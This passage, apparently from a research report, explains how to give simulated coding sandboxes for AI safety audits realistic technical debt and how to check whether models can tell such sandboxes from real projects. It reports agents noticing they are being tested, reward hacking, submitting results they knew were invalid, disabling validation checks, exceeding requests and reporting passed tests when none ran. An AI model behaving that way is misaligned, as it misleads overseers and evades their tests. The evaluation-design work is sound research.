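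In one of the dead-code cases, the agent added a new function with a branch that can never run. Most dead methods in real programs have been dead from the start, so code that has never run can be realistic, but it needs a reason, such as a feature the team planned and then dropped. A builder can also imitate how working code becomes dead by writing a replacement for a function, switching its callers to the new version and leaving the old one in place.

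The amount of debt is easier to control. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) makes versions of a project with 1 to 60 bugs by giving an agent a budget for the number of files, passages and lines it has to change. The same approach could produce versions of a sandbox that differ only in their amount of debt.

### Writing comments that admit debt

A comment can only admit debt that the code has, so its wording should come last. The following procedure is a proposal based on the counts of real comments described earlier, not a published method:

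1. Decide how many comments to add, and choose a type for each according to its share in comparable projects.
2. Choose a position for each one. Most should be inside functions, near error handling, conditions or definitions.
3. Look for a shortcut of the right type at that position. If there isn't one, add it or choose another position.
4. Choose an author and a date from the project's history.
5. Give a language model the surrounding code and a few real comments as examples, and ask for the note that this developer might have left at the time.
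6. Check every function, ticket, version and person that the comment mentions.

For the shortcuts in step 3, a builder could draw on the data set of Velasco and colleagues, which contains 142,817 smells from popular Python projects and gives the exact position of each one. But 88% of these are variable or function names that break a convention, while only about 3% are functions with too many parameters and about 3% are overly broad exception handlers. The data set also leaves out types of smell that Pylint detected unreliably or found fewer than 100 times, so it is more useful for choosing where to put a given smell than for deciding how many of each kind to add.

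The model in step 5 will probably write clear, complete sentences unless the prompt discourages this. Many real TODOs are poor, so some of its comments should be as unhelpful as "fix this". The model should not see the task that the tested agent will get, or it may write comments about that task.

Generating a short comment costs very little. Most of the work is in finding a suitable shortcut and checking the references.

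### Every trace needs a cause

With all four methods, each trace of debt needs a cause that is supported by the rest of the project. Any function, ticket or version named in a TODO, for example, has to be one that exists or could plausibly have existed.

| The comment mentions | The project should contain |
|---|---|
| A function | The function, or an old commit that removed or renamed it |
| A ticket | Other tickets from the same period with similar numbers |
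| A library version | A dependency file with a version from about that time |
| A colleague | Commits by that person |
| A workaround | Code that avoids the problem, and a library that has or had it |

A reference can be out of date, like the Hadoop comment about a finished issue, but that issue had really existed. An agent can search a whole project for a name in seconds, so it may find an invented reference that a human reader would never check. Models sometimes react to such details, as Kimi K3 did to the invented identifier in the continuation audits.

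### A worked example: a service with 20,000 lines

Suppose a builder has a simulated delivery service with 20,000 lines of Python and 2,500 comments. If 1.86% of the comments admit debt, the service needs

2,500 × 0.0186 ≈ 47

such comments. In Maldonado's data, 71.84% of them were about design, which gives

47 × 0.7184 ≈ 34

comments about design debt. Of the other 13, about seven would say that something is incomplete, one would ask for tests, and the rest would concern known bugs or documentation.

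Both rates are illustrative. They vary by language and project, and they come from Java code, whereas this service is in Python. At PENTACET's rate of 1.1%, the total would be 28 comments instead of 47. The share of design debt ranged from 42% to 84% across projects, so 20 to 39 of the 47 comments could be about design.

One of the 34 could come from a migration that nobody finished cleaning up:

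```python
 1  def quote_xml(parcel):
 2      # TODO: remove once the depot scanners use quote_json (SHIP-412)
 3      weight = max(parcel.kilos, parcel.litres / 5)
 4      if parcel.country in ISLANDS:
 5          weight = weight + 1
 6      reply = post(XML_URL, to_xml(parcel, weight))
 7      return read_price(reply)
 8
 9  def quote_json(parcel):
10      weight = max(parcel.kilos, parcel.litres / 4)
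11      if parcel.country in ISLANDS:
12          weight = weight + 1
13      reply = post(JSON_URL, to_dict(parcel, weight))
14      return reply["price"]
```

The builder writes the history first and then derives the code from it:

| Date | What happened | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Ana wrote `quote_xml` to get prices from a delivery company. | `XML_URL` in the settings and an XML library among the dependencies |
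| March 2022 | The company introduced a new interface, and Jonas copied the function to make `quote_json`. The depot scanners still needed the old one. | The clone (lines 3–5 and 10–12), the TODO and ticket SHIP-412 |
| November 2022 | Ana switched the scanners to `quote_json` while working on another ticket. | A dead function and an outdated TODO |
| May 2023 | The company changed how it charges for bulky parcels. Jonas updated the only function still in use. | The 5 in line 3 and the 4 in line 10 |

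The order of these events matters because, if the price rule had changed before November 2022, the scanners would have shown wrong prices and somebody would probably have corrected `quote_xml` as well.

The rest of the project has to agree with this history. A search for `quote_xml` should find its definition and perhaps an old test, but no other callers. The helper functions `to_xml` and `read_price` should be dead too, unless something else uses them. The version history should show Jonas as the author of line 2. Any ticket from 2023 needs a number well above 412.

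Not all of the other 46 comments need a story this long. A note such as "add more tests" only needs to sit above a function that has few tests.

### Preparing the details with an environment blueprint

These details are hard to keep consistent if an auditor invents files during the test. An environment blueprint is a plan, prepared before the audit, that specifies the workspace files, the target's system prompt and tools, and how the auditor should run the scenario. The auditor then doesn't have to make these up while questioning the target.

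Language models can write most of a blueprint. One model suggests situations in which an agent could misbehave, and another turns each into a one- or two-page story about the setting, the work, the important files and the oversight. A reviewer model checks the story for coherence and realism. A model then expands it into the full blueprint, which is also reviewed. At the story stage, a sandbox builder could add a history of the project's debt, like the table for the delivery service.

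Researchers tested blueprints in 160 Petri audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They used 16 scenarios about code sabotage and ran each one five times with a blueprint and five times with only a short summary. The blueprint versions had the same directory structure every time and similar file contents. Without a blueprint, the auditor invented a new environment for each run. The target said something about the data looked like a mock-up or a test in three of the 80 audits without blueprints and in none of the 80 with them. These numbers are too small to show that blueprints make audits more realistic, and the researchers didn't measure the realism win rate. They designed the blueprints mainly to make the tasks less suspicious, not to add technical debt.

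File contents that are only similar between runs may not preserve the debt. If the auditor writes `quote_xml` from scratch in each run, it may leave out the TODO or use the same number in both functions. It would be safer to store the finished files in the workspace and have the auditor copy them exactly.

### Common faults

Debt that matches real totals can still look artificial if the builder spreads it evenly. *SmellBench* has exactly 42 cases from each of its seven projects, which is convenient for a benchmark, but real smells gather in large, complicated classes. In the delivery service, the pricing module might have nine TODOs and the address module none, because prices changed every year while the address format stayed the same.

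Generic wording is another fault. "TODO: improve error handling" could go above almost any function, so a model can write it without having read the code. Real developers do write such comments, but they also write specific ones about depot scanners, difficult customers or a colleague who is on holiday until Monday, so a project needs both kinds.

A sandbox also looks suspicious if every TODO is relevant to the agent's task. If the 47 comments were spread at random across 20 modules of equal size, only two or three would be in the module the task concerns. A builder who writes every comment with the task in mind gives the agent hints and may turn the comments into bait. To avoid this, the builder can add all the debt before choosing the task.

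Finally, added debt can look too recent. If the version history shows that all 47 comments were written on the same afternoon, the debt won't look like the result of years of neglect. The code should show its age too. The oldest modules might use a logging library that developers stopped using in newer ones, and some TODOs should mention people who haven't made a commit since 2021.

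## How can a builder check the result?

A builder can compare a sandbox's technical debt with that of real projects, train a program to tell sandboxes from real projects, or ask people and models to pick the real project from a pair. None of these checks is routine. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulated environments, concludes that researchers have good ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done too little work on whether it resembles what it simulates.

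### Comparing the debt with real projects

The builder first needs a reference set of real projects in the same language and of similar size and age. Size matters because large projects tend to have a smaller share of debt comments than small ones. The set also shouldn't rely too heavily on one source. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* chose 100 sessions by drawing from each repository in turn, with at most four from any one. A purely random draw would have taken about 31 from a single repository.

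The builder then runs the same detector on both sets and calculates a few numbers for each project:

| Property | Number to calculate |
|---|---|
| Density | Debt comments per thousand lines |
| Type | Share of debt comments that concern design |
| Placement | Share of debt comments in the tenth of files that have the most |
| Age | Median age of the debt comments still in the code |

One number per project is better than one per file, because files in the same project share authors and coding habits and so aren't independent observations.

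Equal averages are not enough, as these invented densities show:

| Projects | Debt comments per thousand lines | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Five real projects | 0, 1, 1, 2, 11 | 3 |
| Five sandboxes | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 |

The averages match, but most of the real projects have very little debt and one has a lot, while the sandboxes are all alike. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect this. For every value *x*, it compares the share of projects in each set with a density of *x* or less, and takes the largest gap:

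*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

Three of the five real projects have a density of 1 or less, but none of the sandboxes do, so *D* is 0.6. With five projects on each side, chance could easily produce a gap that large. For *n* real projects and *m* sandboxes, the gap has to exceed roughly

1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

to be significant at the 5% level. With 50 of each, that is 0.27. The formula is less accurate if many projects have the same value, such as zero. In that case, the builder can shuffle the labels "real" and "sandbox" a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the actual one.

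Testing four properties at the 0.05 level carries about a 19% risk of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on. A result that isn't significant may only mean that there were too few projects, so the builder should also look at *D*.

A builder with only one sandbox can't run this test, but can compare the sandbox's density with those of the real projects in the reference set. A density outside the middle 90% is a reason to re-examine the sandbox, though one in ten real projects also falls outside that range.

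### Training a classifier

A classifier can find combinations that separate statistics miss. For example, a sandbox might have a normal number of TODOs and a normal spread of dates, but its oldest TODOs are in its newest files.

1. Collect equal numbers of real projects and sandboxes.
2. Calculate the features for each one, such as the numbers in the first table, clone coverage and the share of dead functions.
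3. Set some whole projects aside for testing. If files from one project end up in both training and testing, the classifier can simply recognise the project.
4. Train the classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on the projects set aside.

If the test set has equal numbers of each kind of project, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. With 50 test projects, guessing would score between about 36% and 64% in 19 out of 20 trials, so an accuracy of 60% would be weak evidence of anything better than guessing. With 400 test projects, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%.

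High classifier accuracy means that the sandbox code differs from real code, but an agent might not notice the difference. Accuracy near 50% means only that the classifier couldn't tell them apart using the features it had, and a better classifier might still succeed.

A classifier may also separate sandbox projects from real ones using features unrelated to debt. If every real file in the collection starts with a licence header and no sandbox file does, the classifier can label almost every file correctly from its first line. Copyright years, line endings, the number of commits and folders of third-party packages can provide similar shortcuts. To find them, the builder can shuffle one feature's values among the test projects and see how far the accuracy falls. Related features, such as a licence header and a copyright year, may carry the same information, so it also helps to remove them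 together and retrain the classifier.

If the classifier relies on a shortcut that an agent can also see, such as missing licence headers, the builder should fix it in the sandbox. The builder should remove from the data any differences that no agent will see and that come only from how the projects were collected, such as "sandbox_017" in a file name. A second classifier that uses only the debt features will then show how much of the remaining difference comes from debt.

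A builder can also split the real projects into two random groups and train the same classifier to tell them apart. It should do no better than chance. If it does better, information is leaking from the training projects into the test projects.

### Asking people and models to choose

In a paired choice, the builder shows a judge two code samples, one real and one from the sandbox, and asks which is real. The samples should be about equally long, come from similar parts of their projects and appear in random order. The test should also include pairs of samples from two real projects, because even real material doesn't always score 50%, as the continuation audits showed.

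The real samples should also resemble the sandbox in ways that aren't under test. The continuation audits tempted agents to misbehave, so the researchers made sure that 10 of the 30 real sessions used for comparison contained misbehaviour. Otherwise a judge could have taken any misbehaviour as a sign of a test.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), people rated synthetic coding sessions, rather than repositories, from 1 to 3 on points such as whether a real agent might behave that way and whether the events were believable. Average ratings are useful for comparing two versions of a sandbox. But they have no equivalent of the 50% expected from guessing between a real and a synthetic session, so a rating of 2.6 doesn't show whether the same people could have picked the synthetic session out of a pair.

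Ratings can also bunch together. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), three models rated the realism of Petri audits from 1 to 10. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance), was at most 0.15 for realism, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the target's behaviour. The researchers think alpha was low for realism mainly because most of those ratings fell in a narrow band. When nearly every audit gets an 8, even small disagreements make alpha very low.

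Using models as judges is cheap, but somebody should check their judgments against people's. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 65 hand-labelled transcripts to check the judges that looked for remarks about being tested, but they did not validate the realism win rate this way. Developers can tell a builder whether a model's reasons make sense, but not what a model will notice, because an agent may check references that a person would skip.

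### An experiment that isolates debt

These checks can show that a sandbox differs from real projects, but they can't show that its technical debt reveals it as a sandbox. To test that, a builder needs two versions of the same project that differ only in their debt.

Slater and colleagues came fairly close when they ran Petri audits with and without a real codebase for the auditor to draw on. They used two auditors and two targets, with 20 audits for each combination. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the codebase lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other, on a scale from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the scores were already below 2 without the codebase, so they could fall only slightly.

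The auditor still built a new scenario for each run, so the codebase may have changed the task as well as the surroundings. An experiment on debt would have to set the task and the files in advance. It would also need a pilot run to find tasks on which the target misbehaves often enough for a drop in misbehavior to be visible.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better model for the design. It studies unnecessary precautions by coding agents, such as backing up data that a program can easily regenerate. The benchmark has 200 pairs of tasks from 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in a pair have the same code revision, dependencies, goal and tests, but differ in one piece of evidence about whether a precaution is needed. In 89 pairs the difference is in the repository, and in the other 111 it is one sentence in the instructions. Two experts independently checked every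 pair to confirm that nothing else differed and that the agent would come across the evidence during the task.

A builder could adapt this design to debt:

1. Choose real projects that have plenty of debt and working tests.
2. For each project, write a task that doesn't concern the debt but requires the agent to open files that contain it.
3. Make a second version without the debt. Keep the program's behaviour, the tests and the instructions the same.
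4. Have two people check each pair.
5. Run both versions with real tools and with simulated ones.

Real tools run the agent's commands in a container. If the tools are simulated, a model writes the output instead, and it should copy the prepared files exactly. The tools should otherwise be the same. Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the public version of the DISH method, can supply the same real harness for both setups.

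The four combinations could produce win rates like these invented ones:

| Version | Real tools | Simulated tools |
|---|---|---|
| With debt | 43% | 12% |
| Without debt | 33% | 10% |

Here debt raises the win rate by 10 points with real tools but by only 2 with simulated ones, because the judge recognises the invented command output whether or not the code has debt. The interaction is the 8-point difference between these two effects. A researcher who tested only simulated tools would conclude that debt hardly matters, even though it would matter much more in a better sandbox.

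The researchers should also record whether the agent misbehaves, whether it completes the task, how many steps it takes and which files it opens. Removing debt usually makes a project shorter, so a third version could replace the debt with the same amount of ordinary code. A fourth could contain artificial debt, to test the builder's own method.

The researchers can analyse the pairs with a paired permutation test, as Luo and colleagues did. If debt has no effect, the labels "with" and "without" are interchangeable within each pair. A program swaps them at random in some of the pairs, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the actual one.

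Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of debt could be small. On average, agents took unnecessary precautions in 48.4% of runs without the key evidence and in 24.2% of runs with it. But most of that drop came from the two kinds of task where the evidence is in the instructions. In the other two kinds, where it is mostly in the repository, the rate fell from 39.2% to 30.2% and from 21.8% to 20.9%, and the second drop could easily be chance. Agents may pay less attention to facts in the code, which is where debt always appears.

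### How many comparisons the experiment needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in the win rate from 33% to 43%. The lower figure is about what Kissane and colleagues achieved with real resources, and the higher one is what the original sessions scored in the continuation audits. (The judges and the real sessions were different, so this is only a plausible size for the effect.) The usual formula for the number of comparisons in each group is

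*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 0.33 and 0.43, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.221 + 0.245) / 0.01 ≈ 366

A slightly different version of the formula gives 369, so the experiment needs about 370 comparisons per group. Detecting a rise of only 5 points, from 33% to 38%, would take about 1,430. Detecting an interaction of a given size takes roughly twice as many comparisons per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

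The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they aren't if researchers compare each audit with many real sessions. An audit with an obvious flaw will lose nearly all its comparisons. If there are *m* comparisons per audit and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With 25 comparisons per audit and an invented correlation of 0.2, the factor is 5.8. The experiment then needs about 2,150 comparisons, from 86 audits, in each group. By the same calculation, the 1,250 comparisons that Kissane and colleagues made for each method would be worth about 215 independent ones. That is plenty to detect the large rise they found, but not enough to detect a rise of 10 points. Their audits also shared the same 25 real sessions, which the formula doesn't account for.

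Pairing can make many of these runs unnecessary, because whatever makes a project look real or fake mostly affects both versions. The continuation audits compared each continuation with its own original. With just ten sessions, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference ran only from −4.0 to +1.5 percentage points.

Versions of a project with and without debt would benefit in the same way, though probably less, since the agent would start a new session each time. If the difference in win rate varied between projects with a standard deviation of 20 points (again invented), detecting an average difference of 10 points would take

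7.85 × 20² / 10² ≈ 32

projects. Researchers could estimate the actual standard deviation from a pilot with about ten.

### Tuning to one judge

If a builder keeps changing a sandbox until a judge model accepts it, the changes may only exploit that judge's weaknesses. In that case, the score rises even though other models can still distinguish the sandbox from real code.

Part of the improvement may also be luck. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor try each audit several times and kept the most realistic attempt. For Sonnet 4.6, the win rate was 25.8% when they used the same comparisons to choose the attempt and to score it. It fell to 17.6% when they scored the chosen attempt against other real sessions, which was still better than the 8.9% for ordinary audits. For Opus 4.8, the win rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, slightly below the 2.0% for ordinary audits, so the apparent improvement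 was almost entirely noise.

New real sessions don't help if the judge is easy to fool. In another of their experiments, in which each model judged audits of itself, ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 66% with Haiku 4.5 but only 3% with Opus 4.7. A builder who used only Haiku 4.5 would have thought the ordinary audits needed no improvement. Critique refinement carries a similar risk, because the same model guides the changes and judges the result.

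The simplest protection is to hold back at least one judge and one set of real projects until the end. The final judge should come from a different company than the model that wrote the sandbox, and should be at least as capable as the model under test. If the score rises with the judge used for tuning but not with the final judge, the builder has probably fitted the sandbox to the tuning judge.

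Tuning can also spoil the test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues refined audits of GPT-5.5, the score for how closely the audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The audits looked more real partly because some no longer tested what they were supposed to. After each round of changes, a builder should check that the original task is still there and that the debt hasn't made it easier, harder or impossible.

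## Does added debt change what the agent does?

Technical debt can change how an agent behaves even if the agent never suspects it is being tested, because the agent works from the code and comments it reads. It may treat a TODO as an instruction, believe an outdated comment, copy a shortcut, or spend so long reading clutter that it never finishes the job. A change in misbehaviour after a builder adds debt therefore doesn't by itself show that the sandbox has become more convincing.

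Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measure how well coding agents work, not whether they misbehave. The evidence is fairly good on whether agents copy shortcuts from existing code, but limited on whether TODOs change what they do.

### TODOs as instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a price in the delivery service from the worked example. The agent finds the TODO to remove `quote_xml` and deletes the function. The team may have wanted that, but it goes beyond the user's request. In a test of whether agents exceed their instructions, the comment could change the result.

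Nobody appears to have measured how often agents carry out the TODOs they come across. The closest evidence concerns project instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention (`print`, for example) while the code consistently used another (`logging`). Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those.

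Xu and Wu think this happens because the agent software presents the file as an instruction and code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. A TODO is also tool output, so it should carry less weight than anything the user has said. But Xu and Wu note that agents do act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter, for instance by following the steps suggested in an error message. A TODO would then have the most influence on an open-ended task such as "tidy up this module".

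Another possible explanation is that agents prefer explicit rules. The instruction file states its rule in words, while the code only shows a habit. Xu and Wu reversed the result by adding a sentence to the user's instruction file that gave existing code precedence, after which 91.4% of choices followed the code, but that sentence was also an explicit rule. Testing agents with a code comment that contradicts the instruction file would help separate the two explanations.

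In one experiment, TODO comments seemed to have little effect on agents. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared clean and messy versions of the same projects. In four projects, Trivedi and Schmitt also removed TODO and FIXME comments, and markers that silence analyser warnings, from both versions. Two of these projects already had similar amounts of comments in both versions, so they show the effect of the markers most clearly. In one, agents used 29.0% fewer input tokens on the clean version than on the messy one before the removal, and 30.6% fewer after it. In the other, they used 5.2% more before and 3.0% more after.

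Trivedi and Schmitt conclude that the markers have a negligible effect on what agents do. But they removed the markers from both versions, so any effect common to both would cancel out. Token counts also don't show whether an agent did something nobody had asked for. The researchers themselves say that a comment such as "keep in sync with metrics/launch_rate.py" can change which files an agent touches.

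### Stale and false comments

An outdated line in an instruction file can send an agent to a path that no longer exists. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three active projects whose instruction files named a path that developers had since moved. Two Claude models fixed 22 bugs with the outdated line left in, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs.

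| What the stale line described | Runs that used the old path |
|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 |

Agents used the stale line when their task led them to it. In the first project, they ended every fix by running the tests, but none of the tasks in the last project needed the file that had moved.

The agents still fixed nearly every bug. With the stale test command, Sonnet 5.5 typically made about eight tool calls per run instead of six. The command ran no tests because the old test folder was gone, but the shell still reported success because Sonnet had passed the output through a second program that shortens it. In 19 of its 40 runs, Sonnet's first check of its fix ran no tests.

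Almost all runs recovered within a few calls. But an agent that stopped at that point and announced that the tests had passed would look dishonest to a reader who didn't know about the stale line, which the transcript often wouldn't reveal. The agent mentioned the instruction file first in only 2 of the 133 runs that used an old path, and no agent corrected the file.

Comments in code probably influence agents less than instruction files do, if Xu and Wu are right about why agents follow the files. Most of the evidence on comments comes from simpler tests in which a model answers without exploring a project. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly worked out what a short function returns, then abandoned its answer because of a false comment that the main step had no effect. This is a single example with an old model, and a current agent could run the function to see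 the result.

The content of the comments also matters. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) started weaker models' solutions with comments written by stronger models. Comments from correct solutions increased the number of problems solved by 17.2% on average. Comments from failed solutions gave no reliable gain, and comments written for a different problem reduced the number solved by 20.8%. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments generated from faulty code, which describe the bug as if it were intended, did not help models repair bugs and sometimes made them slightly worse at it.

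A sandbox builder who adds a wrong comment to the code can make the task harder or cause the agent to make mistakes that look deliberate. For example, an agent might leave out a password check because of a false comment that the caller has already done it, and a judge looking for sabotage might mistake the omission for sabotage.

### Shortcuts as precedents

Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with identical tasks in different surroundings:

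- In 96 tasks, an agent wrote a new web application in a repository. The repository held secure versions of other applications, insecure versions, or no other applications. The new application didn't depend on any of them.
- In 20 pairs of tasks, an agent filled in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one version than in the other. For example, it either had or lacked a check that keeps the program within its own memory.

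In the web tasks, insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of correct and secure applications by 3.4% on average, compared with no neighbouring code. In the C and C++ tasks, the share of secure code was 35.4% lower with insecure examples than with secure ones. The paper defines the gap as one rate minus another, so both figures are apparently percentage points. They aren't directly comparable because the baselines differ. Every agent's code was less secure in insecure surroundings, including that of agents using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers tested only on the C and C++ tasks.

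Flaws that couldn't occur in the new application had little effect on it. This suggests that agents copy particular patterns and don't just become careless when the existing code is poorly written. A HACK in the address module may therefore not affect an agent working on prices, but the agent might copy one in the next function. Agents copied more flaws when told to follow the existing style and fewer when warned about the existing code, but no prompt stopped the copying.

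Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to review their own flawed code for bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. The agents could evidently recognise most of the flaws, but they may not have noticed them while writing. Their explanations could also be wrong, although the comparison between secure and insecure surrounding code confirms that existing code influenced what they wrote.

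These were security flaws, and they spread without a HACK comment. Such a comment might make a shortcut look accepted, or it might discourage the agent from repeating it. Researchers could test this by adding the comment to half of the insecure examples.

### Clutter

Messy code seems to make agents do more work but not fail more often. Trivedi and Schmitt tested this with six pairs of repositories, made by having agents either degrade a clean project, for example by duplicating logic and adding dead code, or clean up a messy one, without changing its behaviour. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

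| Measure | Clean code compared with messy code |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 91.3%, compared with 92.1% |
| Input tokens | 7.1% fewer |
| Output tokens | 8.5% fewer |
| Returns to files already edited | 34% fewer |

The agent passed slightly more tests on messy code, but the difference is negligible. On messy code, it more often went back to check files it had already changed. Individual tasks differed widely from the averages, with the change in input tokens on the clean version ranging from a 47% decrease to a 44% increase. The researchers dropped the runs furthest from the median, nearly one in ten, and these may have included some in which the agent got lost. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser they used to measure cleanliness, though the result for tests passed does little to promote it.

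*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of real code that nobody had altered for the experiment. CodeHealth is a score from 1 (worst) to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates from code smells. One of the researchers works at CodeScene. The sample was 465 pull requests by coding agents in 246 repositories. Four review agents examined each pull request and a fifth agent fixed the problems they found. The researchers repeated this with three different models.

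They predicted that better code would cost fewer tokens, and fitted this equation for each model:

log(tokens) = *β* · CodeHealth + *γ* · log(changed lines) + language + repository

The last two terms allow for differences between programming languages and between projects. The prediction would hold if *β* was negative for all three models and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero for at least two. The researchers registered this before any pull request had completed the whole process, although some reviews had already run.

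| Model | Fewer tokens per point of CodeHealth | Fewer tokens for typical healthy code than for typical unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.1% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 4.8% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 21.8% |

The prediction held, with all three intervals excluding zero. The last column compares scores of 9.7 and 2.8, the medians of the healthy and unhealthy groups, so the savings per point accumulate over a gap of 6.9 points. Pull request size doesn't explain the result, because it was unrelated to CodeHealth in this sample.

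File length may explain this effect, however. The median file length was 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one. When the researchers added file length to the equation, they could no longer detect an effect of CodeHealth for any of the models. They think poor structure leads to long files, which then take more work to read. But long files may take more work whatever their quality, and this sample isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

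Gullstrand Heander and colleagues measured the effort agents spent reviewing and fixing code, not whether the agents behaved well. The reviewers took more turns on unhealthy code without finding more problems. Most audits end after a fixed number of turns, so if debt slows the agent under test in the same way, the audit may end before the agent reaches the part where it could misbehave.

### Less misconduct in a more realistic test

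An agent can also fail to notice an opportunity to misbehave, as some models apparently did in the more realistic scenarios of Petri 2.0. For that release, in January 2026, Anthropic added a realism filter like the one described earlier and revised the scenarios by hand, for example by adding specific names and places. The researchers tested both changes on ten models.

| Change | Median relative drop in evaluation awareness, Claude models |
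|---|---|
| Revised scenarios | 21.7% |
| Realism filter | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These drops are relative, so a model that mentioned a test in 20% of runs (an invented figure) would mention one in about 10.5% after a 47.3% drop. The measure covers only what models say. Anthropic took those remarks into account when it revised the scenarios, and had no concrete evidence of how far unspoken awareness fell. Neither change was designed to add technical debt, so the 47.3% drop doesn't show what adding a few hundred TODOs would do.

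The rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most of the models, except for a fall in unprompted initiative, which Anthropic attributed to missed opportunities. Added debt could also cause an agent to miss opportunities.

A fall in misconduct is hard to interpret because the agent may have noticed the opportunity less often or misbehaved less often when it did notice. If an agent notices the opportunity in a share *e* of the runs and misbehaves in a share *m* of those, the researchers measure *e* · *m*. The figures below are invented.

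| Sandbox | Notices the opportunity (*e*) | Misbehaves if it notices (*m*) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| With debt | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| With debt, and the agent is less suspicious | 45% | 20% | 9% |

In the second row, the measured rate of misbehavior is half what it was, although the agent is exactly as willing to misbehave as before. In the third, the measured rate hasn't changed, although the agent is twice as willing to misbehave when it thinks the work is real.

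Researchers can partly correct for this by recording which files the agent opens and calculating the rate only among runs where it opened the relevant one. However, an agent can open a file and still overlook the opportunity in it. Agents that search more thoroughly may also behave differently from the rest. It is simpler to put the opportunity where the agent can't miss it, like the impossible check in the audits by Kissane and colleagues. In those audits, greater realism left the hacking rate about the same.

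### A disabled check

Debt can also make it unclear what counts as misconduct. In the invented code below, somebody has switched off a check on one kind of upload but not on the other:

```python
1  def publish_prices(table):
2      # temporary, remove after release
3      # check_limits(table)
4      upload(table)
5
6  def publish_discounts(table):
7      check_limits(table)
8      upload(table)
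```

A user asks the agent to publish a new table of discounts by noon. The check rejects the table because one discount is 90%. The agent comments out line 7, and the table is published.

The comment on line 2 doesn't make clear what to remove. It could mean that somebody should remove the comment marks so that the check runs again, or that the team wants to get rid of the check. The file also gives no indication of whether the release has happened. A judge could read the agent's decision in at least three ways:

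| Reading | What the agent was thinking | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | The check ought to run, but it is in the way. | The agent remarks that the discount is probably an error, then publishes it anyway. |
| Honest mistake | The team is getting rid of this check. | The agent looks up the release date and concludes that the check is obsolete. |
| Followed convention | This is how the team deals with a failing check. | The agent copies the comment from line 2 to its own change. |

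The transcript often won't contain any of this. Agents rarely said where they had got the stale paths from, so an agent that doesn't mention the comment on line 2 hasn't necessarily ignored it. The readings also overlap, because an agent may follow a convention while knowing it is a bad one. In the study by Sun and colleagues, agents could usually recognise a flaw that they said they had copied.

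A clear admission is better evidence because an agent that calls its own method invalid and then uses it has not made an honest mistake. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that would inflate their scores. Judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and the agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

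Agents also switch off checks when the code has no precedent for doing so. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent responded to a type error by silently commenting out the broken validation code and leaving TODO placeholders. So a comment like the one on line 2 can't excuse every bypass in a project that contains it.

A control version shows how much the comment matters. The builder runs the same task on a copy without line 2, and on another in which both checks are active. These rates are invented:

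| Version | Runs in which the agent bypasses the check |
|---|---|
| Disabled check with the comment | 30% |
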